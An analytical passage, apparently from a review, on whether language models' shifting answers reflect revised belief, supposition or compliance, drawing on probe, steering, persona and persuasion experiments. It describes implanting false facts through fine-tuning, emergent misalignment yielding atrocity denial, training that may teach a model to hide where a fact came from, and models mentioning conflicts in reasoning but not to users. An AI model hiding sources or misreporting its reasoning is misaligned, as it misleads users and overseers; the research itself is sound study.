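The steering experiment comes closer to showing what the decoded state does. The researchers found a point in the first half of the reasoning where they could decode the answer that the model hadn't chosen, and couldn't decode the chosen one at any layer. They saved a state h′ from that point, restarted the reasoning there, and changed the model's state h at every tenth token to

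(h + 2h′) · |h| / |h + 2h′|.

The fraction restores the state's original length, so only its direction changes. They stopped before the final answer and measured the margin between the two answers, which is the true answer's score minus the false answer's score.

An intervention counted as a success if it moved this margin in the intended direction, which would happen half the time by chance. On factual questions, attempts to strengthen the true answer succeeded 66.7 percent of the time in Gemma and 83.3 percent in Llama. For strengthening the false answer, the rates were 85.4 percent in Gemma and 75.5 percent in Llama. In a second task, the models had to work out what a pronoun referred to, as in "The bee landed on the flower because it had pollen", and the rates were between 67.3 and 82.6 percent.

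The success rates, which reach 85.4 percent, can include interventions that left the answer unchanged. If the margin in favour of "Paris" fell from 6 to 5.8, the intervention would count as a success even though the model still answered "Paris". The results show that the decoded states, or something that accompanies them, influence the choice. A belief would have this influence, but so would a hypothesis that the model was made to dwell on, or a plan to write a certain word. And because the model went on writing between interventions, the added state could have put "New York" into the reasoning, where later steps would read it like any other text.

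The researchers also asked whether a model can report its own scores. They showed it 30 questions labelled 1, 2 or 3 according to how dominant an answer had been, without explaining the labels, and asked it to label new questions. On factual questions, the models were right 42 to 54 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. Adding a "New York"-like state to a question raised how often Gemma reported a high score for the false answer from 17 to 47 percent. So the models have some access to whatever the score measures. But people can report their plans and the ideas they are considering as well as their beliefs, so this result doesn't show which of these the score measures.

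### The functionalist defence

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues would dispute the way this choice between explanations is framed. They adopt a functionalist view, on which beliefs are internal maps that guide behaviour, rather than the view that believing something means holding it true. They argue that studies that start from truth cannot easily separate what is true from what a model takes to be true. Belief dominance avoids this problem because it can be calculated without labelling any state as true or false.

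They also deny that the definition makes their result trivial. A representation can guide the next few words without affecting the final decision, so an effect on the decision has to be shown separately, and the steering experiment gives evidence of one. This is some progress toward Herrmann and Levinstein's use criterion for belief, the one that truth probes have most trouble meeting.

However, functionalists don't usually count every state that guides behaviour as a belief. They distinguish beliefs from desires, intentions and suppositions by what causes them, how they combine with other states and which actions they affect. Before calling the decoded "New York" a belief, a functionalist would want to know whether it affects anything besides the answer to the question that prompted it. These experiments measure only that answer and the reasoning before it.

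The detailed results suggest that the score may cover more than one kind of state. When the models gave the true answer, the false one was often still fairly dominant, as we would expect if they had considered and rejected it. When they gave the false answer, the true one had usually almost disappeared. The researchers take this asymmetry to mean that overriding prior knowledge requires more conviction. But when the prompt told Llama to treat the user as authoritative, it gave false answers with "New York" less dominant, and "Paris" more so, than with the other prompts. A model might look like this if it was following the instruction but still represented the right answer. The near-absence of "Paris" in the other cases fits a revised belief, though "Paris" could also be hard to decode just because the model had no reason to discuss it.

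## What changes inside a model during conversation and role-play

Most of the experiments so far put one false claim before one question. A conversation can change a model's answers more, because each reply becomes part of the text the model reads next. Lampinen and colleagues and Sturgeon and colleagues both used truth probes to see whether anything inside a model changes along with its answers, and their results seem to conflict. In the first study, the probe's classifications reversed over a conversation, while in the second, they hardly changed when the model played a historical figure.

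### Scoring both answers to a question

Lampinen and colleagues worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B and wrote two kinds of yes/no question. Generic questions, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", should have the same answer in any conversation. The other questions were about the topic of a particular conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective conscious experiences). The factual answer was "yes" as often as "no", so a probe couldn't succeed by telling the two words apart.

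The researchers added each possible answer as the assistant's reply, one at a time, and recorded the residual stream while the model processed the word "Yes" or "No". This let them examine answers that the model wouldn't have given. They trained a logistic regression probe on 90 percent of the generic questions and kept the rest for testing. Their main measure is

margin = Σ [φ(*q*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ⁺) − φ(*q*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ⁻)],

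where φ is the probe's raw score, *a*ᵢ⁺ is the factual answer to question *q*ᵢ and *a*ᵢ⁻ is the other one. If "No" scores 3 for the question about sound and "Yes" scores −2, that question adds 5 to the margin. If the scores later become −1 and 2, it adds −3. A negative total means that the probe ranks the non-factual answers higher overall.

### The opposite-day control

The first test used a children's game in which the user announces that it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. In the scripted replies, the assistant plays along, for example by agreeing that the Earth is larger than the sun. Gemma's accuracy on general facts then fell from 99.0 to 11.8 percent, and the margin of a probe trained without the game became negative.

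Playing opposite day is unlikely to have convinced Gemma that sound travels through empty space. Lampinen and colleagues suspected that their original probe did not separate the factual answer from the answer the prompt called for. They therefore added opposite-day versions of the questions to the training set and kept the factual labels, so the new probe had to rank the factual answer higher even when the game called for the opposite answer.

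They then replayed two scripted conversations that Gemma hadn't written. One was a published exchange about a model's consciousness. In the other, the assistant begins by describing the power of chakras, which are energy centres in some spiritual traditions, and ends by calling itself a god. The table gives the accuracy of Gemma's answers.

| Questions | No conversation | Opposite day | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
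|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

Guessing would give about 50 percent, so a score of 0 means that Gemma consistently answered from the conversation's point of view. The probe's margin likewise stayed roughly the same for generic questions but became negative for questions about the conversation's topic, even though its training included the opposite-day examples. The reversal appeared around layers 24 to 26, the first layers where a probe could reliably read facts, and lasted through the later ones.

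The fall to 63.3 percent on identity questions fits this pattern. Lampinen and colleagues classify "Are you a large language model?" as a generic question, but it is relevant to a conversation in which the assistant claims to be a god.

The 12-billion-parameter Gemma showed similar but weaker reversals, and the 4-billion-parameter model showed little change, perhaps because it makes less use of long contexts. In Qwen3 14B, the researchers could reproduce only the opposite-day result, because the model's accuracy on the consciousness questions was 52.2 percent before any conversation, too close to chance for a reversal to be meaningful.

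### Why the researchers infer role-play

Lampinen and colleagues think these changes come from the role the model is playing, and doubt that its beliefs have changed. Their most direct evidence is a script in which two copies of a language model argue about whether they are conscious. After a few turns, the probe's output switched back and forth with the side the model was playing.

A settled change of mind wouldn't produce these swings, but an unsettled one might, just as a juror with no firm view can be swayed by whichever lawyer spoke last. If the questions came after each speech, the latest speech always supported the role just played, so either the role or the latest argument could explain the swings. Role-play is the simpler explanation, because the earlier speeches remained in the context and a reasoner weighing all the evidence should have swung less each time.

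The researchers also held the consciousness conversation live with Gemma, keeping the user's side as close to the script as they could, and the margin reversed there too. They take this as support for role-play, since the change doesn't depend on whether the model wrote the replies. But with fixed weights, the same text gives the same activations whoever wrote it. The live conversation shows that the scripted replies were natural enough to be informative. It doesn't show whether the replies changed a belief or set up a role.

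Their third piece of evidence is that stories had much less effect than conversations. When the assistant's reply was a science fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, the margin for questions about it barely changed. A story about a language model that becomes conscious changed it somewhat more, but still far less than the conversations did. This counts against simple copying, since the stories also supply the non-factual answers. It is compatible with belief revision, since a model revising its beliefs should discount an obvious fiction.

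Smith and colleagues used a similar contrast to support the opposite conclusion, that telling Gemini it was Qwen had changed its belief about itself. Prompting it with "Pretend you are Qwen" or asking it to be a much less plausible character didn't have the same lasting effect. In both studies, explicit pretence had a weaker effect than a claim that wasn't marked as pretence, and the dispute is over how to interpret the latter.

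The opposite-day control can't settle this either. The table shows which answer to a question about the conversation's topic should score higher, depending on what the probe tracks.

| What the probe tracks | No conversation | Opposite day | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual truth | Factual | Factual | Factual |
| The answer the prompt calls for | Factual | Opposite | Opposite |
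| What the current character thinks is true | Factual | Factual | Opposite |
| What the model believes, if the conversation changed its belief | Factual | Factual | Opposite |

In the opposite-day game, the required answer differs from the truth, but the character still knows the facts. The last two rows are identical, and both match what the researchers found. The control therefore makes mere obedience a less likely explanation, but it doesn't help us choose between a character's belief and the model's own.

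In another test, the user followed the chakras conversation by saying that the model had been under evaluation and asking it to review its replies. The scripted assistant then criticised them. After this exchange, the margin for the chakras questions moved much of the way back but stayed below zero. The recovery could have happened because the model took on a new role as critic or because good criticism changed the model's beliefs. Oddly, the margin for generic questions got worse, while accuracy on them stayed at 94.8 percent.

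### A direction can change its effect

A conversation can reverse the effect of steering. Lampinen and colleagues trained another probe on the state just before the answer, to predict whether the factual answer was "yes". Steering Gemma along the probe's direction with no conversation in the prompt made it answer "yes" more often. After the chakras conversation, the same steering made it answer "no" more often to the chakras questions. After the consciousness conversation, steering had roughly the same effect as with no conversation.

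So a direction can have opposite effects in short and long prompts. If that also holds for the directions read at the answer, a negative margin might mean either that the model now treats false claims as true or that the direction no longer has the same function. We can't tell which from the steering experiment, because it used states at a different position. The researchers acknowledge they haven't shown that the states they read at the answer cause anything.

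### Playing Darwin

Sturgeon and colleagues used 15 historical personas whose mistaken beliefs are well documented. Ten were real people, such as Charles Darwin and Marie Curie, and five were general types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each persona they collected 120 "era-believed" statements, which are false but would have been accepted by the persona, and 120 "era-false" statements on matched topics, which the persona would have rejected. Darwin would have accepted that a luminiferous aether transmits light, but not that the Sun orbits the Earth. Both claims are false, so their truth value alone can't explain a difference between their scores.

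The main model was Llama 3.3 70B. The lightest methods put a description of the persona in the system prompt, or placed up to 32 biographical questions and answers before the test. Persona fine-tuning trained the model on 300 answers written in character. A heavier method, Open Character Training, starts from a short description of the character's voice and worldview. It trains the model to prefer in-character answers over its own answers, then trains it on self-descriptions written as the character.

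For comparison, the researchers studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. In their main version, they trained the model on bad medical advice. The test statements for this version included denials of historical atrocities and praise for the people responsible.

The truth probe learned from 1,600 plain statements and read the last token of each test statement, which appeared in a user's message. To compare models, Sturgeon and colleagues rescaled the scores:

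*z* = (*s* − *s*_false) / (*s*_true − *s*_false),

where *s* is a statement's raw score and the other two terms are the averages for known false and known true statements. The lift is the value of *z* after training minus its value before. If a claim goes from 0.30 to 0.35, its lift is 0.05, or one twentieth of the distance from typical falsehood to typical truth.

They also tested behaviour by putting a false claim into the model's earlier reply. In one test, the user replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In the other, the user asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. The results for Llama were as follows.

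| Training | Probe lift | Defends the claim | Reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Character training | 0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The lifts aren't strictly comparable. The figure for character training matches a figure the study gives elsewhere for the shift in era-believed statements minus the shift in era-false ones. On that measure, at layer 56, character training scored 0.201 and persona fine-tuning −0.029, so the order stays the same. The lift for emergent misalignment covers only the two kinds of claim about atrocities, while its behavioural rates cover all 13 kinds of statement. The lifts in the smaller Qwen 3 8B followed a similar order, at 0.04, 0.089 and 0.15.

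### How much did the role change?

The system prompt alone made Llama identify as the persona every time. It also raised the raw score of era-believed statements relative to era-false ones by 0.86 at layer 56, and the difference was positive for all 15 personas. But the era-believed statements still scored close to the era-false ones and far from the true region. Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that prompting selectively protects the persona's mistakes without making the model represent them as true.

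Some of this protection has little to do with the individual persona. At layer 30, the difference was 0.88 with biographical examples, 0.67 with facts about other personas, and 0.33 with encyclopedia-style facts about unrelated subjects. The layer 30 results are also doubtful, because the probe there ranked true and false statements no better than chance once they were in chat format. At layer 56, its AUROC was 0.92.

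The behavioural tests support the view that persona fine-tuning is shallow. In one example from Sturgeon and colleagues, the fine-tuned Darwin asserts that the aether carries light, but when challenged, he says he is no physicist and shouldn't have spoken with such certainty. This might only be acting, since the training described Darwin as modest and ready to admit uncertainty. But modesty can't explain why the fine-tuned personas gave up most of the false claims from their era, since they defended the true ones 64.9 percent of the time.

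Someone properly supposing that Darwin's physics is correct should draw its consequences while in character. The fine-tuned models did so in only about a third of cases, which looks more like producing lines that fit the character than reasoning from that supposition.

Character training made Llama deny modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the base model did, and it lowered the probe scores of true claims that the persona's era rejected. Prompting, biographical examples and persona fine-tuning had no clear effect of that kind. A model that adopts a worldview should change its verdict on truths as well as falsehoods, so these results are some evidence of a changed view, though a thoroughly learned role could also explain them.

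Emergent misalignment had the largest effect on the probe. The amount of training doesn't explain this, because character models trained on the same number of examples with the same settings showed less lift and much less commitment. In one matched comparison on Llama, the character model defended 3.3 percent of its false claims, while the misaligned model defended 45.8 percent.

Defending a claim doesn't always mean believing it. The misaligned models also defended ordinary factual errors at high rates, often by just repeating the claim, although the lift for those errors was only about 0.01 in Llama. The evidence for a changed view is strongest for the claims about atrocities, where the probe's reading also shifted. Even there, any change in belief came from training the weights, not from something the model read.

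### Why one probe reversed and the other barely moved

The two studies differ in several ways that could affect the result.

| | Lampinen and colleagues | Sturgeon and colleagues | Has anyone tested the difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token read | The answer "Yes" or "No" | The end of a statement | Only indirectly |
| Speaker | The assistant | The user | Yes, with no significant effect |
| Probe training | Questions and answers, with and without opposite day | Plain statements outside any chat | In part |
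| Subject | Topics the conversation had discussed | Mistakes common in the persona's era | Not separately |
| Source of the role | Several turns of conversation | A prompt, examples or training | Not separately |

Sturgeon and colleagues scored the statements again as the assistant's own words and report no significant change. The speaker had seemed a likely explanation for the original scores, because when a user tells "Darwin" that the aether carries light, the model may represent the claim only as the user's. An answer given by the assistant belongs to the character, so its score might reflect what the character thinks.

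Differences in probe training haven't been fully tested as an explanation. Lampinen and colleagues found similar reversals whether or not the training set included opposite day. Sturgeon and colleagues compared frozen probes with retrained ones and found that persona fine-tuning barely moved the truth direction (cosine similarity of about 0.97). Neither team tried the other's probe on its own prompts. Model size is an unlikely explanation, since the reversals were stronger in larger Gemma models and Llama 70B is larger than any of them, though the two families may differ in other ways.

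In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) trained truth probes on Llama 3.1 8B using uncontroversial statements and no persona. They then gave the model a one-sentence system prompt telling it to respond as a liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican. Without a persona, a linear probe assigned claims that liberals tend to endorse a median probability of 86 percent of being true. The liberal persona raised this to 98 percent, and the conservative persona lowered it to well below 50 percent. Accuracy on uncontroversial statements stayed high.

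A verdict can therefore reverse without a long conversation, opposite-day training or an answer from the assistant. The main remaining explanations are token position and subject matter. Kozlowski and colleagues read the last token of the prompt, where the model has to prepare its answer. Sturgeon and colleagues deliberately read the end of the statement, before the tokens that introduce the assistant's turn.

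Some direct evidence indicates that the token position where a measurement is taken matters. Kozlowski and colleagues also measured how personas changed the angles between pairs of concepts, such as good–bad and liberal–conservative. The differences between the two personas were about twice as large at the last token as when the researchers averaged over the tokens after the system prompt. If truth probes behave the same way, either measuring at the end of the prompt overstates a role's effect or measuring at the end of a statement understates it.

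Subject matter probably contributes as well. Claims about the aether contradict settled science that the model has learned well, while many of the political claims are contested. Gemma got more than a fifth of the chakras questions wrong before the conversation began, so the conversation had a weaker view to overturn. Separating the two explanations would require reading the same statements at both positions.

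The studies also measure different things with their probes. A margin between the right and wrong answers reverses as soon as the wrong one scores higher, even slightly. Sturgeon and colleagues measured how far false claims moved towards the average true statement, and a claim can move part of the way without counting as a reversal.

### Beliefs that shift as text accumulates

Outside experiments, models often take on roles that nobody assigned. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models for their positions before and after debates, persuasion sessions, reading and web research. The questions were about moral dilemmas and safety for the debates and persuasion sessions, which lasted up to ten rounds, and about politics for the reading and web research. To test whether models acted on their positions, the researchers gave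 them tasks in which each choice of tool implied a stance.

After debate, GPT-5 changed 54.7 percent of its stated positions, and its actions changed in 40.6 percent of cases. When another model tried to persuade it with information, those figures were 72.7 and 43.3 percent. Claude 4 Sonnet's actions changed more often than its statements after debate, at 40.0 percent compared with 24.9 percent. Grok 4 changed 27.2 percent of its stated positions after reading long political texts, but 10.8 percent after doing its own web research.

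When GPT-5 and Claude faced persuasion, their stated positions mostly moved in the early rounds, while their actions kept changing as the conversation went on. We would expect a revised belief to affect actions in this way, and repeating the persuader's words wouldn't be enough to do so. But the actions shared the conversation's context and topics, so a model still arguing one side of a debate might choose the same tools. Geng and colleagues define belief by statements and behaviour and leave internal representations to later work.

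Geng and colleagues also tested whether the reading task changed answers because the texts contained relevant information. For each political topic, they masked up to 200 of the most closely related sentences. This had no consistent effect. With conservative texts, Grok 4 changed 90 percent of its answers on a selected set of topics both before and after 200 sentences were masked, while the rate for DeepSeek-V3.1 fell from 16.7 to 6.7 percent. They conclude that the overall framing of the text matters more than specific facts.

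That would suggest that the model picked up a role from the author more than that it revised its beliefs based on evidence. But the texts could be up to 80,000 words long, so most of the argument remained. A long defence of tradition could give a reader reasons to reconsider gun control without mentioning guns. The percentages are also rough, since they come from only ten topics.

Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, studied the effect of a single message more closely. After a model answered a factual question, the user asked again, agreed, or objected, sometimes supplying a right or wrong answer. Most of the effect came from the supplied answer. Objections that didn't supply an answer unsettled correct answers but rarely corrected wrong ones.

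In Qwen2.5-7B, a probe trained on the correctness of first answers gave higher scores when the model switched to a correct answer, but also when it repeated a wrong one. A rising score therefore reflected whether the model stuck with an answer more than whether the answer was true. The pattern didn't hold on new questions in four other models, but it is a reason to be cautious about any probe that reads the answer itself, as the Gemma probe did.

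Tran also asked Qwen2.5-7B to judge whether its own answer was true. When a user's wrong answer had replaced a correct one, the probability the model gave to "true" fell by 0.85 on average. The model adopted the user's answer and then rated it as probably false, which looks more like compliance than belief revision.

### Inferring which role is in force

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical account of how such shifts build up. It treats the text as evidence about which concept applies, such as a particular personality, and steering as a change in how likely the concept was to begin with. In the main experiments, Llama-3.1-8B read up to 128 questions of the form "Is the following statement something you would say?", each with an answer that suited a persona such as a psychopath,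 and then answered a new question.

If *p* is the probability of an answer that fits the persona, their equation is

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* · *m* + *b* + *γN*^(1−*α*).

*N* is the number of examples and *m* is the strength of the steering. The constant *b* is the model's starting point, *a* sets how much the steering counts, *γ* sets how much the examples count, and *α* makes each further example count for less.

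Suppose *b* = −4, *γ* = 1 and *α* = 0.5, with no steering. After 4 examples the right-hand side is −4 + 2 = −2, so *p* is about 0.12. After 16 it is 0 and *p* is 0.5, and after 36 it is 2 and *p* is about 0.88. With steering that adds 2, *p* would reach 0.5 after 4 examples instead of 16. A small change in context can therefore change *p* a lot when *p* is near 0.5, but hardly at all when *p* is close to 0 or 1.

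The equation's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with Llama's average answers at steering strengths not used to fit it. The equation could help explain why a few turns of conversation can reverse a model's answers, though Bigelow and colleagues tested sets of examples rather than natural conversations.

The "belief" in this account is about which persona the model is playing. A model could infer from evidence in a conversation that it is playing a mystic, and answer accordingly, without changing its view of chakras. The equation also uses the probability of an in-character answer as its measure of belief, so a good fit to the answers can't show that there is a belief behind them.

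The chakras steering result doesn't fit easily either. In the equation, steering of a given strength adds the same amount whatever the context. *a* would have to change sign during the conversation for the push towards "yes" to become a push towards "no". Lampinen and colleagues steered the answer, not a persona, so their result doesn't refute the account, but it suggests a limit to it.

### Which explanation each finding favours

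| Finding | Explanation it favours |
|---|---|
| Wrong answers on opposite day | Compliance, because an instruction alone produced them |
| Reversed probe scores after the consciousness and chakras conversations | Supposition or revision, more than bare obedience |
| Swings between the two sides of an argument | Supposition within each speaker's role |
| Weak effect of stories | Supposition and revision equally |
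| Historical personas from prompts or light fine-tuning | Compliance, because the false claims score low and, after fine-tuning, seldom guide further reasoning |
| Historical personas from character training | Supposition, with some signs of a changed view |
| Emergent misalignment | A changed view of some claims, caused by training and not by evidence |
| Reversed scores for contested political claims | Supposition, though a planned answer would also fit |
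| Changed statements and actions after debate or persuasion | Revision or supposition, more than copying |
| Shifts that survive the masking of relevant sentences | Supposition, weakly |
| Gradual adoption of a persona from examples | Supposition, with the model inferring which role applies |
| Qwen adopting a user's answer and rating it as false | Compliance |

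## Which experiments would separate the three

Most of the results so far rest on one or two measurements, which can make one of the three explanations unlikely but rarely two of them. To separate all three, researchers would need to run several tests on the same fact in the same model. The table lists nine tests and gives each explanation's prediction for a model that has read the travel guide. The table is based on the definitions of revision, supposition and compliance, not on a published protocol.

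| Test | Revision | Supposition | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the frame: "In reality, where is the tower?" | Rome | Paris | Whichever city the new question seems to call for, probably Paris |
| Switch the instruction or the audience | Still Rome when the user wants the model's own view, whoever will read it | Paris once an instruction ends the supposition, whoever will read it | Changes with the instruction, and with the audience if the model is deferring |
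| Vary the credibility of the source | Rome more often after a better source | No effect inside the frame | No effect, unless the source changes what the task seems to call for |
| Withdraw the claim | Paris again, if the retraction is credible | Paris again, whoever withdraws it | Paris again, if the task now calls for it |
| Ask for consequences the guide never states | They fit Rome everywhere | They fit Rome inside the frame | They fit Paris, or mix the two cities |
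| Give the model a decision in which a false answer costs something | Acts on Rome | Acts on Paris | Acts on Paris |
| Decode the tower's actual location with a probe trained across contexts | Rome | Paris | Paris |
| Change the stored city inside the model | Answers and decisions change together | Only answers inside the frame change | At most the answer to the exercise changes |
| Patch the state formed after the guide into a question unrelated to the guide | Rome affects the answer if the tower's location matters to it | Little effect, unless the frame comes with the state | Little effect, or a stray "Rome" |

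### Asking for the model's own view

The simplest way to leave the frame is to ask where the tower really is, but the model could still answer "Rome" as a character in a story. A firmer test is to tell the model which source to use. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave five models 100 factual questions, each with a one-sentence "document" containing an error, such as the wrong director of a film. One instruction was to answer only from the document. The other was to use the model's own knowledge, with a warning that the document might contain errors.

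All five models gave the document's answer every time when told to use only the document. When told to use their own knowledge, GPT-5.5 still gave the document's answer in 6 percent of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 8 percent, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 12 percent, Llama 4 Maverick in 51 percent and DeepSeek V3 in 71 percent. A model that had revised its belief would have given the document's answer as its own view. GPT-5.5, Claude and Gemini seldom did, so revision is the least likely explanation for them. Supposition and compliance both predict that a model's answer will change with the instruction.

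The higher figures for Llama and DeepSeek may be partly due to the models not knowing the right answers. On a larger set of 450 questions, the five models answered only 40 to 62 percent correctly without a document, so they often had no right answer to return to. The percentages also leave out replies that matched neither answer. Such replies made up about a third of Claude's and half of Gemini's, judging from the breakdown by how famous each subject was.

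Another problem is that the instruction came before the document. A model that has just read a warning about errors may never believe the document, so the two runs could differ in belief as well as task. Putting the instruction after the document would fix this, because the model's states would be identical in both runs until the instruction began.

A model's written reasoning may not show why its answer changed. In a companion study, *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked eight models to reason step by step. In 71 cases, a model accepted a false claim when the user reported a conflicting source and rejected it under the own-knowledge instruction, or the reverse. The two pieces of reasoning had an average similarity of 0.78, compared with 0.82 for pairs with the same answer and 0.14 for unrelated pairs. In one pair, Claude recited the same facts about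 a Japanese astronomer in both replies, then went along with the claim that he was a politician in one and rejected it in the other. Self-rated confidence was a little more informative, but for obscure facts its correlation with whether the model had known the answer was only 0.13.

Varying whether the user will see the model's answer tests specifically for deference. Shapira and colleagues found that models behaved much the same either way, but this doesn't rule out compliance, because a model can follow an instruction even when the user won't see the answer.

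### Changing the reasons to believe the claim

A revised belief should depend on how credible the source is, as in the ferry calculation, and on how well supported the old belief was. An ideal supposer should ignore both. Jeripity Venkata found both patterns in the same models. When the false document came before the question, Claude gave the document's answer for 100 percent of the most obscure subjects and 98.7 percent of the most famous, which looks like supposition or compliance. In another version, the prompt showed Claude its own earlier answer and then reported that a new source disagreed. Claude switched its answer for 95 percent of the obscure subjects but only 72 percent of the famous ones.

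GPT-5.5 changed in almost the same way, but Gemini still followed the document about 95 percent of the time for famous subjects. As with the world capitals, the gap between famous and obscure subjects fits both revision and copying. Researchers who test only one format may be measuring the format's effect as much as the model's behavior.

Arguments also change a model's answers more often than bare assertions do. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) reports that when a model could see its own earlier reasoning, a note with the wrong answer overturned 1.9 percent of its correct answers. Adding a false rationale to the note raised this to 20.5 percent. Notes with the right answer corrected 23.3 percent of its mistakes without a rationale and 71.4 percent with one. We would expect this from a reasoner that revises its beliefs. But a rationale also makes the note longer and may repeat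 the answer, so the comparison needs control notes of equal length that argue badly for the same answer.

Changing the style of evidence is a poor way to vary its credibility. Stating how often a source has been right, as Shapira and colleagues did, is more direct. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side Is Not Enough*, used 86 questions on health, psychology and economics that each of five models answered correctly at least 80 percent of the time. They wrote evidence for a wrong answer as a social media post, an encyclopedia-style article or a scientific paper, then asked the models to use it in a task. Only Claude Sonnet 5 responded much to the format, and it carried out the task less often as the evidence became more formal. The formal versions also contained more detail, which may have given the model more to object to.

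### Taking the claim back

All three explanations predict that the model will return to "Paris" if the publisher admits that the guide contains a misprint, but they differ on what kind of retraction is needed. A supposition should end no matter who retracts it, while a revised belief should end only if the retraction is more credible than the original claim. A good test would compare a retraction from the publisher with one from a stranger who offers no reason.

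Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, studied what happens after a model gives in. They chose questions that a model answered correctly in two wordings, had a user insist on a false answer until the model adopted it, and saved the conversation at that point so they could continue it in several ways. In one experiment, Llama 3.2 3B had to answer again from its own knowledge and disregard earlier claims. It was right in 16 of 46 cases with the full history, and in 42 of 46 when the history contained only the original question and a neutral acknowledgement.

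A model that was only complying or supposing should have recovered even with the full history, because the instruction told it to disregard the claims. Llama's failure to recover is some evidence of revision, but a model that is bad at ignoring text would also fail. The corresponding differences weren't statistically reliable in the Qwen and DeepSeek models. *Reset Is Not Recovery* (2026) found a similar limit in five model and question-set pairings that had shown strong lasting effects. Even when told to start afresh, the models returned to their normal answers only after the researchers removed every message that had pressed the false claim.

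Removing the guide from the context can't separate the three explanations, because its effect on the model ends whichever one is correct. The test has to keep the claim in the context and add a reason to reject it.

A model that fails to recover may not still accept the claim. In an earlier run, Dutta and colleagues counted 126 replies from five models that had the full history in view. Of these, 68 were correct, 20 endorsed the false answer, 36 hedged or declined to answer, and two gave some other answer.

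A correction can also succeed without fully removing the effect of the original statement. Ding (2026), in *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, used short texts such as "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday." The control texts put a dinner on Thursday instead, so the same day appeared but not as the meeting's date. In eight of nine models, the retracted day was still more likely than in the control, with odds relative to the correct day about 1.8 to 10 times as high. A model can show this effect and still answer "Monday", so a small leftover effect after a retraction doesn't show that the model has kept the retracted belief.

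### Consequences the prompt never states

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested belief depth, which they define as how far a false fact spreads to related tasks, how well it withstands challenge, and how closely its internal representation resembles that of real knowledge. They implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, using three methods. The first was a persuasive system prompt, the most effective of 20 candidates for each fact. The second edited the model's weights directly. The third, synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), trained the model on 40,000 generated documents that treated the fact as true, along with ordinary web text.

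One false fact was that cakes normally bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers asked the models to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. With most facts, the prompted model and the SDF model both used the false version, while the directly edited model usually didn't. Copying can't explain how a sentence about cakes affects a maintenance budget, but supposition can, because a system prompt applies to the whole conversation. A model that was only supposing the fact was true would therefore have written the same oven code.

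To test robustness, Slocum and colleagues told each model that its training had included something false and that it should answer according to what it actually believed. They also had each model look for errors in a text that assumed the false fact, and had another model argue against the fact for four turns. The prompted model often gave up the false fact, while the SDF model usually kept it unless the fact contradicted basic knowledge. Slocum and colleagues conclude that the prompt had not changed the model's underlying belief.

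That conclusion is plausible, but the challenges also gave the model reasons to drop the claim. Someone who learned the baking temperature from a website should give it up after hearing good arguments against it, and that wouldn't mean she had never believed it. Keeping a claim despite good arguments against it could even count against revision, since a revised belief should depend on evidence. A fairer challenge would end the frame without adding evidence, for example by moving to a new task in the same conversation.

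In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train one model to believe whatever appears between two "facts" markers in its system prompt. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, putting the relevant fact between the markers before each document, then tested the model on facts it hadn't seen. They measured belief rate, the share of responses that act on the fact without naming the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the belief rate rose from 9 percent in the original model to 86 percent after training on 10,000 facts.

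When the original model used a false fact, it almost always said where the fact came from. That suggests conditional answering, although a model that believed the fact might also name its source. In further training, the researchers rewarded the model for using the fact and never mentioning the markers. They recognise that this could teach it to hide the source without believing the fact any more than before. Some of their questions may also have kept the model answering conditionally. One published example asks how many years passed between the founding of Facebook and the invention of Python "based on this account".

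A missing consequence is also hard to interpret. *MemoReason* (2026) compared reasoning tasks about real documents with matched tasks about fictitious ones. Models were more likely to fail the fictitious version after passing the real one than the other way round. If a model is told that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome but still puts it near the Louvre, it may be complying, or it may be supposing the tower is in Rome while still using a familiar fact about Paris. Researchers could check by asking for the same inference about an invented tower, since the model would have no old answer that could interfere.

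### Decisions with something at stake

A traveller who books a ticket to the wrong city loses money and time, so a model that is trying to help has a reason to use what it takes to be true. The earlier booking request also doesn't mention the guide, as this test requires. Asking the model instead to decide what to print in the guide's index would keep it inside the guide's frame.

Luo and colleagues varied the stakes of their tasks, but probably not the frame. The low-stakes tasks included updating personal notes, and the high-stakes tasks included drafting an official leaflet. Only GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 refused more often when the stakes were higher. We can't conclude that the other three models believed the false evidence, because the user had supplied it for the task and the models may have assumed it was true only for that purpose.

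Their multiple-choice test gives better evidence about compliance. Some models, especially Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3.6-27B, pointed out the conflict and then chose the document's answer anyway. Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek V4 Pro also noted the conflict more often in their reasoning than in the explanation they gave the user. A model that noted the conflict had detected that the document contradicted what it had learned, so an unnoticed change of belief is unlikely. It might still have compared the two and accepted the document's claim. When a model chose the false answer without mentioning the conflict, all three explanations remain possible.

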